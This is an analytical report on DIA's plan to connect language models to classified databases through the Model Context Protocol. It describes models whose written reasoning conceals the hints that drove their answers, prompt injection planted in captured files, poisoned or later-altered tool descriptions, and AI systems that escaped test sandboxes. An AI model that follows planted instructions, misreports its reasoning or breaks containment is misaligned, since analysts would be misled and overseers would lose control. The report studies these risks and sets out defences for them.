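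An easier approach is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, as many models now do. The analyst can read the steps like a colleague's notes, but there is good evidence that they sometimes don't describe what actually produced the answer.

Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent. In the rest, the written reasoning justified the hinted answer on other grounds.

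Hints like the professor's are common in an intelligence agency. Suppose the analyst uploads a draft in which her supervisor has written that the brigade hasn't moved. The model may favor the supervisor's view and then write a plausible paragraph about satellite imagery to support it. She would take that as independent confirmation, although the model had only repeated her supervisor's opinion and added citations.

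The experiment used planted hints and exam questions, and both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen at DIA. But the experiment does show that written reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. The written steps are still useful because the analyst can judge them as an argument. If one of them is "eight minus six is two, so two have left," she can see what is wrong with it, whether or not that step determined the model's answer. Directive 203 sets much the same standard for people: clear logic, stated assumptions and a fair account of contrary evidence.

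The best reply to Kinney's second demand is that human analysts can't fully meet it either. In a 1977 paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers favored the pair on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one, and explained their choices by the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned the position, and when the researchers asked whether it might have had an effect, nearly all denied it. The language models treated their hints in much the same way.

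ODNI seems to accept that people's accounts of their own reasoning can be unreliable. Directive 203 tells analysts to be aware of their reasoning, but it also requires techniques that "reveal and mitigate bias." An agency that trusts human judgments under those rules can't consistently reject a model merely because the model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable.

The comparison has limits, however. A supervisor knows which analysts have been right before and which ones panic, and can question them over several days. Analysts also make different mistakes, so a second reader often catches what the first one missed. If thousands of people at DIA use the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer at the same time, and their agreement will look like corroboration. Kinney raised a related concern in Tampa, where he said officials were thinking about how not to "over-rely on the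 technology."

DIA could test what influenced a model's answer by running the same question again with one input changed. It could delete the supervisor's draft and compare the answers, whereas an analyst can't forget her supervisor's opinion and think again. If the new answer no longer says that the brigade stayed put, the draft was probably responsible. If DIA removes the satellite report and the model still writes that there are six launchers, the number came from somewhere other than the cited source. Models can give different answers to identical questions, so DIA would need to run each version several times. The gateway must also have recorded which model answered and exactly which passages it received, which is a good reason to design the logs before the platform has many users.

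This would often reveal which inputs mattered, though not how the model works internally, and knowing which inputs mattered is most of what an analyst needs to decide whether to trust an answer. DIA can probably meet the first half of Kinney's standard if it measures how well the platform's citations hold up and fixes the problems it finds. No one can currently meet the second half, as he worded it, with a large language model. A more realistic version would require an argument that the analyst can check and regular tests of what the model's answers depend on.

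Such checks take time, and DIA may not have much of it. On the same panel in Bethesda, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, argued that intelligence could not keep up with 1,000 targets needing updates every day by "human-centered manual approaches." Opening the source behind a claim is also manual work. If each check took two minutes, checking one claim for each of 1,000 targets would take about 33 hours of work a day, enough to occupy four or five people full time. Checking ten claims per target would take more than 40 people.

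## How does the Model Context Protocol work, and what would DIA gain from it?

In the brigade example, the figure of eight launchers came from an old equipment database, which the model could reach only through a connecting program. Programmers have written these for decades, usually a new one for each pair of systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these programs, so an AI application that follows it can use any dataset whose owner follows it too.

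The current version of the MCP specification came out on 28 July 2026 and changed enough that many older explanations of the protocol are now partly wrong. DIA hasn't said which version it uses. The equipment database in the example below is imaginary.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program:

- The host is the application a person uses, such as a chatbot. It runs the conversation with the language model, decides which connections to allow and combines what comes back.
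- A client is a component inside the host that handles the connection to a single server. A host that uses 20 servers runs 20 clients.
- A server sits in front of a dataset or a piece of software and makes it available to hosts.

At DIA, ChatDIA would presumably be the host.

A server receives only what it needs for the current request. The full conversation stays with the host, and one server can't see into another. If the analyst is asking about the brigade because her command is planning a strike, the equipment server receives the brigade's name but not the reason for the question. This suits an agency that shares information on a need-to-know basis. However, much depends on the host, because it gathers material from every restricted database in one conversation.

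A server can offer tools, resources and prompts. A tool is an action that the model can choose to run, such as a search of the equipment table. A resource is data that the application can read from a specific address, such as the database's guide to its abbreviations. A prompt is a template that a user can pick, such as one for comparing a unit's equipment with last year's.

Kinney's plan to query legacy datasets would mostly need tools. Tools can also take actions, such as editing a record or sending a request to a collector, so Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. DIA could avoid much of that risk by starting with read-only tools.

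### One question, step by step

MCP messages use a format called JSON-RPC. JSON represents labeled values as plain text. RPC stands for remote procedure call, in which one program sends another a request to run a named function.

In older versions, the client and server began with a handshake and then kept a session open. The July 2026 version has neither. Each request carries everything the server needs to understand it, so the "session" is now just a series of separate requests. For the analyst's question, it would go roughly like this:

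1. The host starts a client for the equipment server. The client sends proof of what the analyst may access with each request.
2. The client can ask what the server supports. The server replies with the protocol versions it accepts, the kinds of features it offers and sometimes written guidance for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) makes this step optional for clients, because every request states its own version and features anyway. If the versions don't match, the server returns an error that lists the ones it accepts.
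3. The client asks for a list of tools. For each one, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts. The list can depend on the analyst's permissions, so she need not learn that a restricted tool exists.
4. The host gives the model these descriptions along with the analyst's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call.
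5. The server searches the database and returns the result. The host passes it to the model, which uses it to write the answer.

The call in step 4 might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_equipment",
    "arguments": {
      "unit": "14th Missile Brigade",
      "type": "launcher"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
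      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The server might reply:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "14th Missile Brigade: 8 launchers. Last updated 2024-08-19. Record EQ-20731."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The number 7 matches the reply to the request, and "complete" means the server has finished. If the database contained two brigades with similar names, the server could instead reply that it needs more input and include a question for the analyst. The client would then repeat the call with her answer. If the model had written a date in the wrong format, the server could return an error describing the problem, and the model could try again.

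MCP specifies the format of this reply but doesn't check whether its contents are true. The figure is still two years old, and the date appears only because the person who wrote the server decided to include it. DIA could make the date mandatory through an output schema, a list of fields that a server publishes and must then include in its results. If DIA required a date, a record number and the name of the producing office from every server, the platform would have most of what an analyst needs for a Directive 206 endnote.

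The protocol also helps DIA meet Kinney's demand that it be able to show where information came from. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on the release candidate describes standard labels for tracing a request. Engineers can use them to follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server contacts next, all in a single record. This works only if DIA turns tracing on and the old database keeps usable logs.

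### How much work the standard saves

Suppose DIA has 5 AI applications and 20 datasets, and every application needs every dataset. Without MCP, programmers would write a connector for each pair, or 5 × 20 = 100 connectors. With MCP, they add client software to each application and write one server for each dataset, or 5 + 20 = 25 pieces of software. The applications may still open 100 connections when they run, but programmers don't have to write code for each one.

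The gap widens as DIA adds applications. A sixth would need 20 more connectors without the standard, but only one more client with it. According to AFCEA, Kinney said in Bethesda that analysts would one day be able to build their own agents, so the difference could matter a great deal. If 200 analysts each built an agent that needed its own connectors to 20 datasets, DIA would need 4,000 connectors.

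But the original case needs 100 connectors only if every application uses every dataset. If each of the 5 applications needed only 4 datasets, 20 connectors would be enough, fewer than the 25 pieces that MCP requires. MCP requires fewer pieces only when applications use more than 5 datasets each on average.

DIA's plan also weakens the argument for MCP somewhat. If analysts do everything through ChatDIA, connecting that one application to 20 datasets takes 20 connectors without MCP or 21 components with it. MCP would reduce the work only if DIA runs several applications or replaces the one it has. Kinney seems to expect both, since he wants agents and easily replaceable parts.

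The client software probably takes little work, because many commercial AI products already include it and developers can download free kits for building more. Each server takes more work, most of which has little to do with MCP. DIA hasn't published real durations, but suppose for illustration that every connector, client or server takes two weeks to program and each dataset takes 12 weeks to prepare. MCP would cut the programming by three-quarters, from 200 weeks to 50. Preparing the 20 datasets would still take 240 weeks, so the total would fall by only about a third, from 440 weeks to 290.

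### What each old database still needs

Kinney's counterpart at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Michelle Aten, is also worried about data. On the Tampa panel, she said her agency was setting common standards so that data would not become "the long pole of the tent" when new AI tools arrived, according to GovCIO Media & Research. Bennet (2026) reports in *DIA CIO Calls for Adoption of Agile, Data-Centric Modernization Models* that DIA's chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, has urged defense and intelligence agencies to move away from "application-centric" systems. In such a system, data is typically stored inside one program in whatever form suits it, which makes the data hard for other programs to use.

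DIA has been working on this for years. As director, Lt. Gen. Robert Ashley called a new data system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), his office's "moonshot," according to Defense Daily's *DIA Looking To Improve Data Interoperability With New ‘Moonshot’ Capability, Director Says*. Ashley, now retired from the Army, moderated the Bethesda panel on which Kinney talked about connecting legacy datasets. It is not public whether those datasets include MARS or any database that feeds it.

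For each dataset, someone has to clean the records, work out what the fields mean, map the permissions and keep the connection working.

Cleaning the data starts with names. The imaginary equipment database might list the same brigade under three spellings because analysts transliterated its name differently. A search for one spelling would miss the records under the other two. Zeros can be a worse problem. If some analysts entered 0 when a brigade had no launchers and others entered it when they didn't know how many it had, the model's answer will be "no launchers" in both cases. Software can find the likely duplicates, but someone who knows the subject has to decide what the zeros mean.

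The fields may also be unclear. Perhaps the database has a column called EQ_CT2, and only a retired colleague remembers that it counts only launchers believed to be in working order. The programmer has to find this out and put it in the tool's description, because the model relies on that description to choose a tool and interpret the result. A wrong description could mislead everyone who uses the tool, rather than a single analyst who misreads the column.

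Permissions are harder to change after the fact. An old database may let anyone with a login read everything, which was acceptable when 40 people had logins. Connecting it to ChatDIA could open it to thousands. MCP lets the client send proof of the analyst's permissions and requires servers to control access, but the database's owners still have to decide who may see which records. It is tempting to give the server one account with broad access to the whole database, but if the server then fails to check each analyst's permissions, everyone can see whatever that account can see.

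Someone also has to maintain the connection after the sprint team moves on. If a database administrator renames a column, the tool may stop working, which people will notice, but if the administrator reuses the old name for different data, the tool will keep working and return the wrong figures. MCP makes a two-year-old launcher count easier to find but doesn't update it, so the analysts who maintain the database still have to do that.

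Even well-prepared datasets may not be comparable. One might count only launchers, while another includes the trucks that carry spare missiles. Even if both followed MCP perfectly, a model that compared their totals would be wrong. For military command networks, *Mission Architecting of C2 Networks* (2026) proposes combining modular interfaces with a shared data model, meaning common definitions of the things the systems exchange information about. DIA would need something similar for the datasets it wants to combine, though it could start with the few fields that analysts compare most often.

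This is a good reason for DIA to begin with what Kinney called "certain" legacy datasets. A few databases with clean records and correct permissions would be more useful than many that analysts come to distrust.

### Where MCP came from and who controls it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation says MCP originally connected a single AI application to a server on the same computer. An agency with thousands of users and strict access rules needs much more than that, and many later changes have made MCP more suitable for large organizations.

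| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | First release, with tools, resources and prompts |
| March 2025 | A new way to reach servers over a network, and a framework for authorization |
| June 2025 | Servers can ask users for missing information, and results can link to resources |
| November 2025 | Trial support for long-running tasks, and a formal governance structure |
| July 2026 | No handshake or sessions, tool names that gateways can read, and a formal process for optional extensions |

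The July 2026 version of the protocol, which removed sessions, probably matters most to DIA. Sessions required a server to store data about each client, so a busy service that ran several copies of a server had to send all of a client's requests to the same copy or let the copies share that data. Now any copy can handle any request, which makes it easier to add capacity and to recover when one copy fails.

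Requests sent over a network now also carry the tool's name in a header, a label outside the main message. If the ChatDIA Gateway works like a commercial gateway, it could use this label, without opening each message, to let every analyst search the equipment database but only a few edit it.

However, the new version is incompatible with some older software. In its release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledged "some migration cost," especially for developers whose servers relied on sessions. The release date, 28 July, falls within the period when DIA's sprint must have begun, so the team may have had to choose between a version that was only days old and one that was about to become outdated. Software can support both versions, but this requires more testing.

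In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced a schedule of two releases a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. If security officials have to approve each update before it reaches a classified network, DIA could easily fall a version or two behind. The project's policy gives DIA some protection, because features marked for removal normally stay in the specification for at least 12 months, although the project can shorten this to 90 days in exceptional cases.

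Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. DIA can therefore use MCP without dealing with Anthropic, even though the Pentagon has broken with the company. Core Maintainers decide which proposals go into each release, and volunteers develop many of the proposals in Working Groups. No public evidence suggests that DIA takes part in these groups, so commercial customers' needs will probably shape the standard more than DIA's.

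There are many such customers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all gave statements supporting the July release, and OpenAI had adopted MCP in 2025 despite competing with Anthropic. The project reports nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits, but this greatly overstates the number of users because companies' build systems download the same kit repeatedly. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, gave better evidence of use in the same announcement, saying that agents now make nearly 20 percent of its monthly interactive queries.

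Government use seems to be at an earlier stage. NASA's *What Is the Model Context Protocol?* describes four to five months of work on trial versions for its Science Cloud, intended to replace repetitive custom programming. DIA wants the same benefit, though NASA can share much more of its data.

### What is "Mission Model Context Protocol"?

The phrase in GovCIO's report from Tampa doesn't match any version of the public MCP standard. It may just be DIA's name for its own set of ordinary servers, or it could refer to an extension. MCP lets organizations add optional features under their own identifiers, and an intelligence agency might want one that attaches a classification marking to every result.

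If DIA built ordinary MCP servers, they would work with commercial products right away. If it wrote its own extension, suppliers would have to add support for it, and if it changed the core protocol, it would lose much of the benefit of using a common standard. Kinney spoke of plain MCP in Bethesda two weeks later, so ordinary servers seem the most likely explanation, but the phrase's meaning isn't clear from the public record.

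### Why not use ordinary programming interfaces?

An application programming interface (API) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. DIA's newer databases probably have APIs already, and an MCP server often just passes requests on to one. But each API has its own names, login method and error messages, and its documentation is meant for programmers to read before they write code. An MCP server describes its tools in a standard form while the application is running, so a model can choose among tools that nobody had connected when the application was written.

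By late 2026, though, a good model can read an API's documentation and write the code to use it. This is probably the best argument against MCP, because needing 75 fewer connectors matters little if an agent can build one in a minute.

The argument is weaker on a classified network. An agent that wrote its own connections would need broad access to the databases, and security officials would have to approve code that didn't exist yet. With MCP, they can review a fixed list of tools in advance, and engineers can log every call in the same way. The *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, also lists easier auditing and more predictable behavior as advantages. MCP has its own security weaknesses, but DIA would know where to look for them.

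MCP also differs from protocols that let agents work with each other. The best known is Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. An agent using it publishes a description of its skills, and other agents can give that agent tasks and track their progress. A collection agent, for example, might spend two days finding out where a brigade went. An MCP call is usually narrower, as when the equipment server looks up a brigade and returns a number.

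Kinney expects DIA to need both MCP and agent-to-agent interaction, and DefenseScoop reports that he foresaw a focus on them over the next two to five years. None of the reports names an agent protocol that DIA has chosen. According to Edwards, Kinney called how agents should interact a question of "tradecraft" that needed more work, so DIA may not have chosen a protocol yet.

### Would "plug and play" free DIA from its suppliers?

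Kinney's case for open architectures is strongest when DIA wants to replace a supplier. Suppose the company that provides the chatbot has written 20 connectors that work only with its own product. If DIA switches to a competitor, someone has to rewrite all 20, which is 40 weeks of work at two weeks each. The company can raise its price because it knows that leaving would be expensive. If DIA has 20 MCP servers instead, it can connect the new chatbot to them. This assumes that the contract lets DIA keep the servers, since a company can write software to an open standard and still own the code.

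Agencies can also lose access to a model suddenly. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). MCP could have made it easier to connect a replacement model to the same data, though it couldn't have prevented the loss.

But replacing a model takes more than connecting a new one, because models respond differently to the same tool descriptions. One might search for the brigade under all three spellings, while another might try only one and return an answer that the database has nothing on the brigade. DIA would have to test the new model on the agency's own questions and probably rewrite some of the descriptions.

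MCP doesn't cover other parts of the platform. If DIA changed its embedding model, it would have to recompute the vectors for every passage in its document store, because vectors from different models generally can't be compared. The gateway may hold the permission rules, the logs and the settings for every user, and MCP doesn't prescribe how to store them. The company that supplies the gateway could therefore become harder to replace than the one that supplies the model.

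The protocol also lacks an established way to transfer large files. Developers had to invent their own methods until November 2026, when the project published a draft extension for uploading and downloading such files. An agency with a lot of satellite imagery and captured video would soon run into this problem. If DIA's supplier has already built its own transfer method, DIA will depend on it until someone rewrites that code.

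Optional features can also undermine a standard over time. SQL, the usual language for querying databases, has been a US national standard since 1986, but moving a large system from one company's database to another's can still take months because each company has added features that customers rely on. The same could happen with MCP extensions. DIA could limit this risk by using only widely supported extensions and asking suppliers to list every feature that works only with their own product.

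MCP would probably reduce DIA's dependence on any one supplier, but nobody can estimate by how much from the published remarks. DIA could measure this by connecting a copy of the platform to another company's model and timing how long it takes to get equally good answers. It would need a second model that security officials had already approved for the same network, and it is not public whether DIA has one.

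## What can go wrong when AI models are connected to classified data?

DIA wants AI agents that work with top-secret intelligence. But in May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate and the US National Security Agency (NSA), recommended using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

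The advice is not binding, and the sprint may not have produced any agents. But a chatbot that chooses MCP tools and reads their output has many of the same weaknesses as an agent. A document may contain an instruction that the model follows, or a tool's description may mislead it. A server may have more access than the analyst using it. An answer may also reveal something the analyst isn't allowed to know by combining facts she is allowed to know.

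ChatDIA runs on JWICS, and the platform probably will too. Attackers on the public internet cannot reach JWICS directly, which greatly reduces some of these risks but hardly affects others.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Suppose soldiers capture a laptop from the missile brigade, and DIA adds the laptop's files to the document store. One file contains a prompt injection, an instruction invisible to human readers that directs any AI system to report that the brigade never left its garrison. When the analyst asks her question, the search finds the file, and the model may follow the instruction as if she had written it.

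Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a website form, and the database behind it would run the command. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the captured file as one sequence of text and predict what comes next. For this reason David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the problem may never have a complete fix. He advises against using a language model where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

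Network isolation prevents the most obvious kind of theft, because a model that follows a hidden instruction to send secrets to a website can't reach the website. An attacker outside the network also can't see whether the instruction worked, which makes it hard to improve the next one.

As part of its job, DIA deliberately brings captured files and foreign web pages onto its networks. An adversary who expects Americans to read a file can hide an instruction to the AI model in it. The British similarly planted documents in 1943, when they let a corpse carrying false invasion plans wash up in Spain so that German intelligence would see them. Those plans had to persuade experienced officers, but a hidden instruction only has to fool the model, and the analyst may never see it. On an isolated network, the more likely harm is a false or incomplete answer.

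The best public evidence on how often such attacks work comes from competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models by planting instructions in emails, code and web pages. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model did something harmful and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies have since replaced those models.

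The half-percent rate is per attempt, and contestants still beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.995^500) of succeeding at least once.

The contestants also had advantages that a foreign intelligence service would usually lack. They could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which action they needed, and could keep trying until something worked. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. A foreign service could still practice on a commercial model. DIA makes this harder by not naming its model, though perhaps not by much. When the researchers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the attacks succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models, depending on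 the model.

An earlier competition shows why outside documents deserve more suspicion than users do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 now-outdated models. Attempts to extract confidential information succeeded 7.8 percent of the time when the attacker typed to the model directly, and 29.8 percent when the instruction was in outside material.

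Newer models are better, but the gap has not gone away. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that OpenAI has since replaced. That model had few failures when attacks came through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The competition's organizers ran five more rounds of testing between early 2026 and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). DIA would need results for the model it uses, preferably from tests with captured documents instead of marketing emails.

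### Misleading or altered tools

A model chooses among MCP tools by reading their descriptions, so whoever writes a description can influence what the model does. The description of a weather tool might include instructions to open a private file first and send its contents somewhere, while the user normally sees only the weather.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested this in July 2026. They tried 45 attacks on 18 models, using 12 setups for connecting models to tools, mostly the software frameworks that developers use to build agents. In each of the 9,720 combinations, a model had access to a legitimate server and a malicious one, and a user asked for something harmless. Some combinations failed to run. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 that produced a result, or 22.9 percent.

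An attack usually counted as successful if the model made the harmful tool call. The researchers confirmed that a planted secret reached their server in only 255 cases, partly because many of the malicious tools were dummies that couldn't send anything. In the other cases, the model still did what the attacker wanted.

The attacks' success depended heavily on the model. They succeeded 0.4 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, since replaced, and 49.7 percent of the time against Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models were not always safer. Mistral Large 3 had a rate of 43.7 percent, about twice that of Mistral Large 2. Kinney wants parts that DIA can swap easily, and DIA would have good reason to repeat the security tests after every swap, because a new model could answer questions about missile brigades equally well and still be a hundred times easier to hijack.

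However, Fable 5's result may somewhat overstate how well it resists attacks. The test used published techniques, which may have appeared in the model's training data, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably try to invent new ones.

The frameworks did little to help. None of them deliberately checked tool descriptions for hidden instructions, and attacks succeeded at rates within three percentage points of each other in nine of the 12 setups. The researchers sent five reports about such problems to four organizations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of LangChain, a popular framework, replied that it was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation." Microsoft pointed out that the attacker must already control a server. That is a reasonable answer for a network where someone has vetted every server, but DIA would have to do that vetting itself because the frameworks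 don't.

Vetting a server once is not enough because a server can often change what it does after approval without anyone having to approve the change, NSA warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance published in May. In one demonstration described there, a malicious server showed a harmless description when the user installed it, then switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description led the AI application to expose the user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server.

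JWICS blocks the easiest version of this attack because a server on the public internet can't send new descriptions to a model on a closed network. Employees also can't casually install tools from the web. But DIA still has to import software and updates from suppliers, and it might approve and import an update that someone tampered with at the supplier.

A model can also use bad data when nobody intends to mislead it. The five countries' agencies warn that models tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. If two offices each offer an equipment database and one describes its own as "the authoritative source," the model may choose that one even if nobody has updated it for two years. The agencies recommend describing tools in a standard format without persuasive language, which would cost DIA almost nothing.

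### Servers with more access than the user

In the brigade example, the analyst had no access to the human source's report about Tuesday night. If an MCP server used one broad account for the report database and didn't check who was asking, she could get that report by asking a reasonable question.

Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with a lot of authority uses it for someone who has less. Prompt injection makes the problem worse, because a hidden instruction in a captured file could make the model request reports unrelated to the analyst's question, and the server would supply them.

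NSA gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in public and private collections. A user who connected GitHub's MCP server could give it access to both at once, so a malicious or compromised tool could copy private material into a public collection. On JWICS, the equivalent would be copying a restricted report into a summary that thousands of people can open. The report would not leave the network, so equipment that monitors the network's edge would not detect the copying.

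Isolation does little to reduce this risk because everyone involved is already inside. Some insiders are also dishonest. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard technician with a top-secret clearance, shared classified intelligence in an online chat group for months before his arrest in April 2023. Someone like him has to know where to look for such material, but an over-privileged server could let him ask for it in plain English. The six agencies give the example of an insider who tells a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs and the evidence in them.

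MCP doesn't prevent confused deputies by itself. Servers are supposed to control access under the specification, but NSA found that many implementations don't even have a login. NSA's warnings about hijacked sessions matter less now, because they describe versions from before July 2026, when the project removed sessions. But an attacker who steals an analyst's access token, the digital credential sent with her requests, might still be able to use it until it expires.

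### Permitted facts that reveal a secret

The system can also give an analyst an answer she shouldn't have even when everything works correctly. Suppose she is cleared to read three records. A collection schedule shows that no satellite or aircraft was watching a garrison on Tuesday night. A widely shared bulletin nonetheless gives the exact time when the launchers left. A captured gate log shows that one civilian repair crew was inside at that hour. Together, the records suggest that someone on the crew was probably the source for the United States, which she isn't cleared to know.

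This problem, called aggregation, is much older than AI. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they revealed something secret. In practice, the effort required gave some protection, because few people would search three databases and compare the times. DIA is building its platform to remove much of that effort, which would also weaken the protection.

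Records can reveal more when combined than they do separately. Permission checks don't catch this problem, called aggregation, because they apply to one record at a time and a user may be allowed to read each one. Nobody can review every combination in advance either, since a set of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

DIA could write rules for combinations it already knows are dangerous, such as collection schedules together with the times of events. It could also have a person review an answer before it goes to a wider audience. A second AI model might detect when an answer gives away a source, but it would need the sources' identities to do this reliably. Those identities would then be in one more system, and the model's refusal to answer would be a clue. None of the competitions or MCP studies measured this risk, so nobody outside government can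 tell how well these safeguards would work.

Isolation keeps the combined answer from foreigners, but the analyst and her colleagues can still see it. It also leaves a lot of valuable material in one place. The six agencies warn that agents attract attackers because they bring together users' questions, an organization's documents and access to its other systems. If a dozen planners at Indo-Pacific Command ask about the same garrison in one week, anyone who reads the chatbot's logs could guess from the questions alone what they are planning.

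### How well the defenses work

No single measure covers all four risks:

| Defense | Where it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on every request | Servers with too much access | Combinations of permitted facts |
| Least privilege | Limiting the damage from any attack | Harm within the access that remains |
| Approved server lists | Unknown or altered tools | Instructions in documents |
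| Separating data from instructions | Instructions in documents | Attacks that still fool the model |
| Logging | Finding attackers and dishonest insiders | Harm that happens before anyone looks |
| Human approval | Actions such as deleting records | False answers that involve no action |

Checking every request is the core of zero trust, which assumes that an attacker may already be on the network. It also keeps permissions current, so if the analyst changed jobs on Monday, she would lose access that day, even if she had never logged out. The six agencies warn against checking permissions only when a system starts up.

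Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access needed for the task. David C recommends a stricter version for language models, in which a model that reads text from someone keeps only the privileges that person would have. An officer in a foreign missile brigade has no privileges at DIA, so a model that had just read his files would have none either. Applied literally, this rule would prevent the platform from comparing captured files with secret reports, which DIA wants it to do.

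A compromise would be to let one model read the captured file without access to tools or other data. Ordinary software would then pass on only a few fixed items, such as a unit's name, a date and a number of launchers. A hidden sentence can't fit into a field that accepts only a number. The number could still be false, but analysts have always had that problem with captured documents.

DIA could record a digital fingerprint of each approved tool description and reject any server whose description no longer matches. That would have stopped the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it wouldn't catch a description that was malicious from the start. Software can search for those, but not very well. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looked for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions.

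Changes to the protocol could do more. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers and found that attacks succeeded more often than on equivalent connections without MCP. They then added a way for servers to prove which capabilities they are entitled to offer and a check that messages are genuine. These changes cut the success rate from 52.8 to 12.4 percent and typically delayed each message by about eight milliseconds. However, the researchers were testing their own design.

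Developers can also mark outside text as data and train models to give it less weight than instructions. David C expects such methods to make attacks harder but not prevent them. He is more skeptical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

A model may recognize an attack and still carry it out. In 4 of the 10 cases where a poisoned tool led Claude Sonnet 5 to make a harmful call, the model first wrote that it was looking at a prompt injection. This is a good reason to have ordinary software enforce limits regardless of what the model writes.

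NSA recommends grouping tools and models by the classification of the data they handle, running servers locally when the data is private, and logging every tool call with its inputs and the identities involved. David C adds that failed calls deserve attention, since attackers usually need several tries. Checking them would be most useful against an insider, who can see the results and adjust. But the six agencies warn that agents' logs are long and repetitive, so DIA would need people and software to read them. It would also need to strictly limit who else can read them.

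People can also approve an agent's actions before they take effect, and the agencies want system designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Approval is less useful in the captured laptop case, because the harm is a wrong sentence on the analyst's screen and there is no action to approve.

DIA hasn't published which of these defenses it uses. In Tampa, Kinney said that work with the chief information officer's staff on compliance, security and zero trust was still to come, DefenseScoop reports. The chief information officer, Edacheril Mathew, seems to take the risks seriously. *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* (Bennet, 2026) reports that at the same conference, Mathew described recent incidents at three major AI companies in which AI systems in cybersecurity tests broke out of the closed environments meant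 to contain them and exchanged information with other AI systems. Mathew was talking about future cyberattacks, but the incidents also matter for DIA's own agents. JWICS as a whole is a much stronger barrier than a test environment, but the software barriers between tools inside it may not be.

On 1 September 2026, DIA asked companies for information about running and modernizing its identity, credential and access management, the systems that establish who someone is and what they may open. *DIA Issues RFI for Planned ICAM Modernization* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the work would cover classified and unclassified networks and include zero trust and updates to older systems. Replies were due by 15 September. Bennet doesn't connect the request to the sprint, and DIA may have planned it long before the sprint began.

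The platform depends on accurate records of who may see what, but DIA was only surveying the market for help with those records while Kinney's team was already connecting old databases. DIA obviously has an identity system now, and it may be good enough for a limited launch. The safest datasets to connect first would be those that every ChatDIA user may already read in full, because a server with too much access to them could not reveal anything users aren't allowed to see.

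## When would AI agents act for DIA, and where would people stay in charge?

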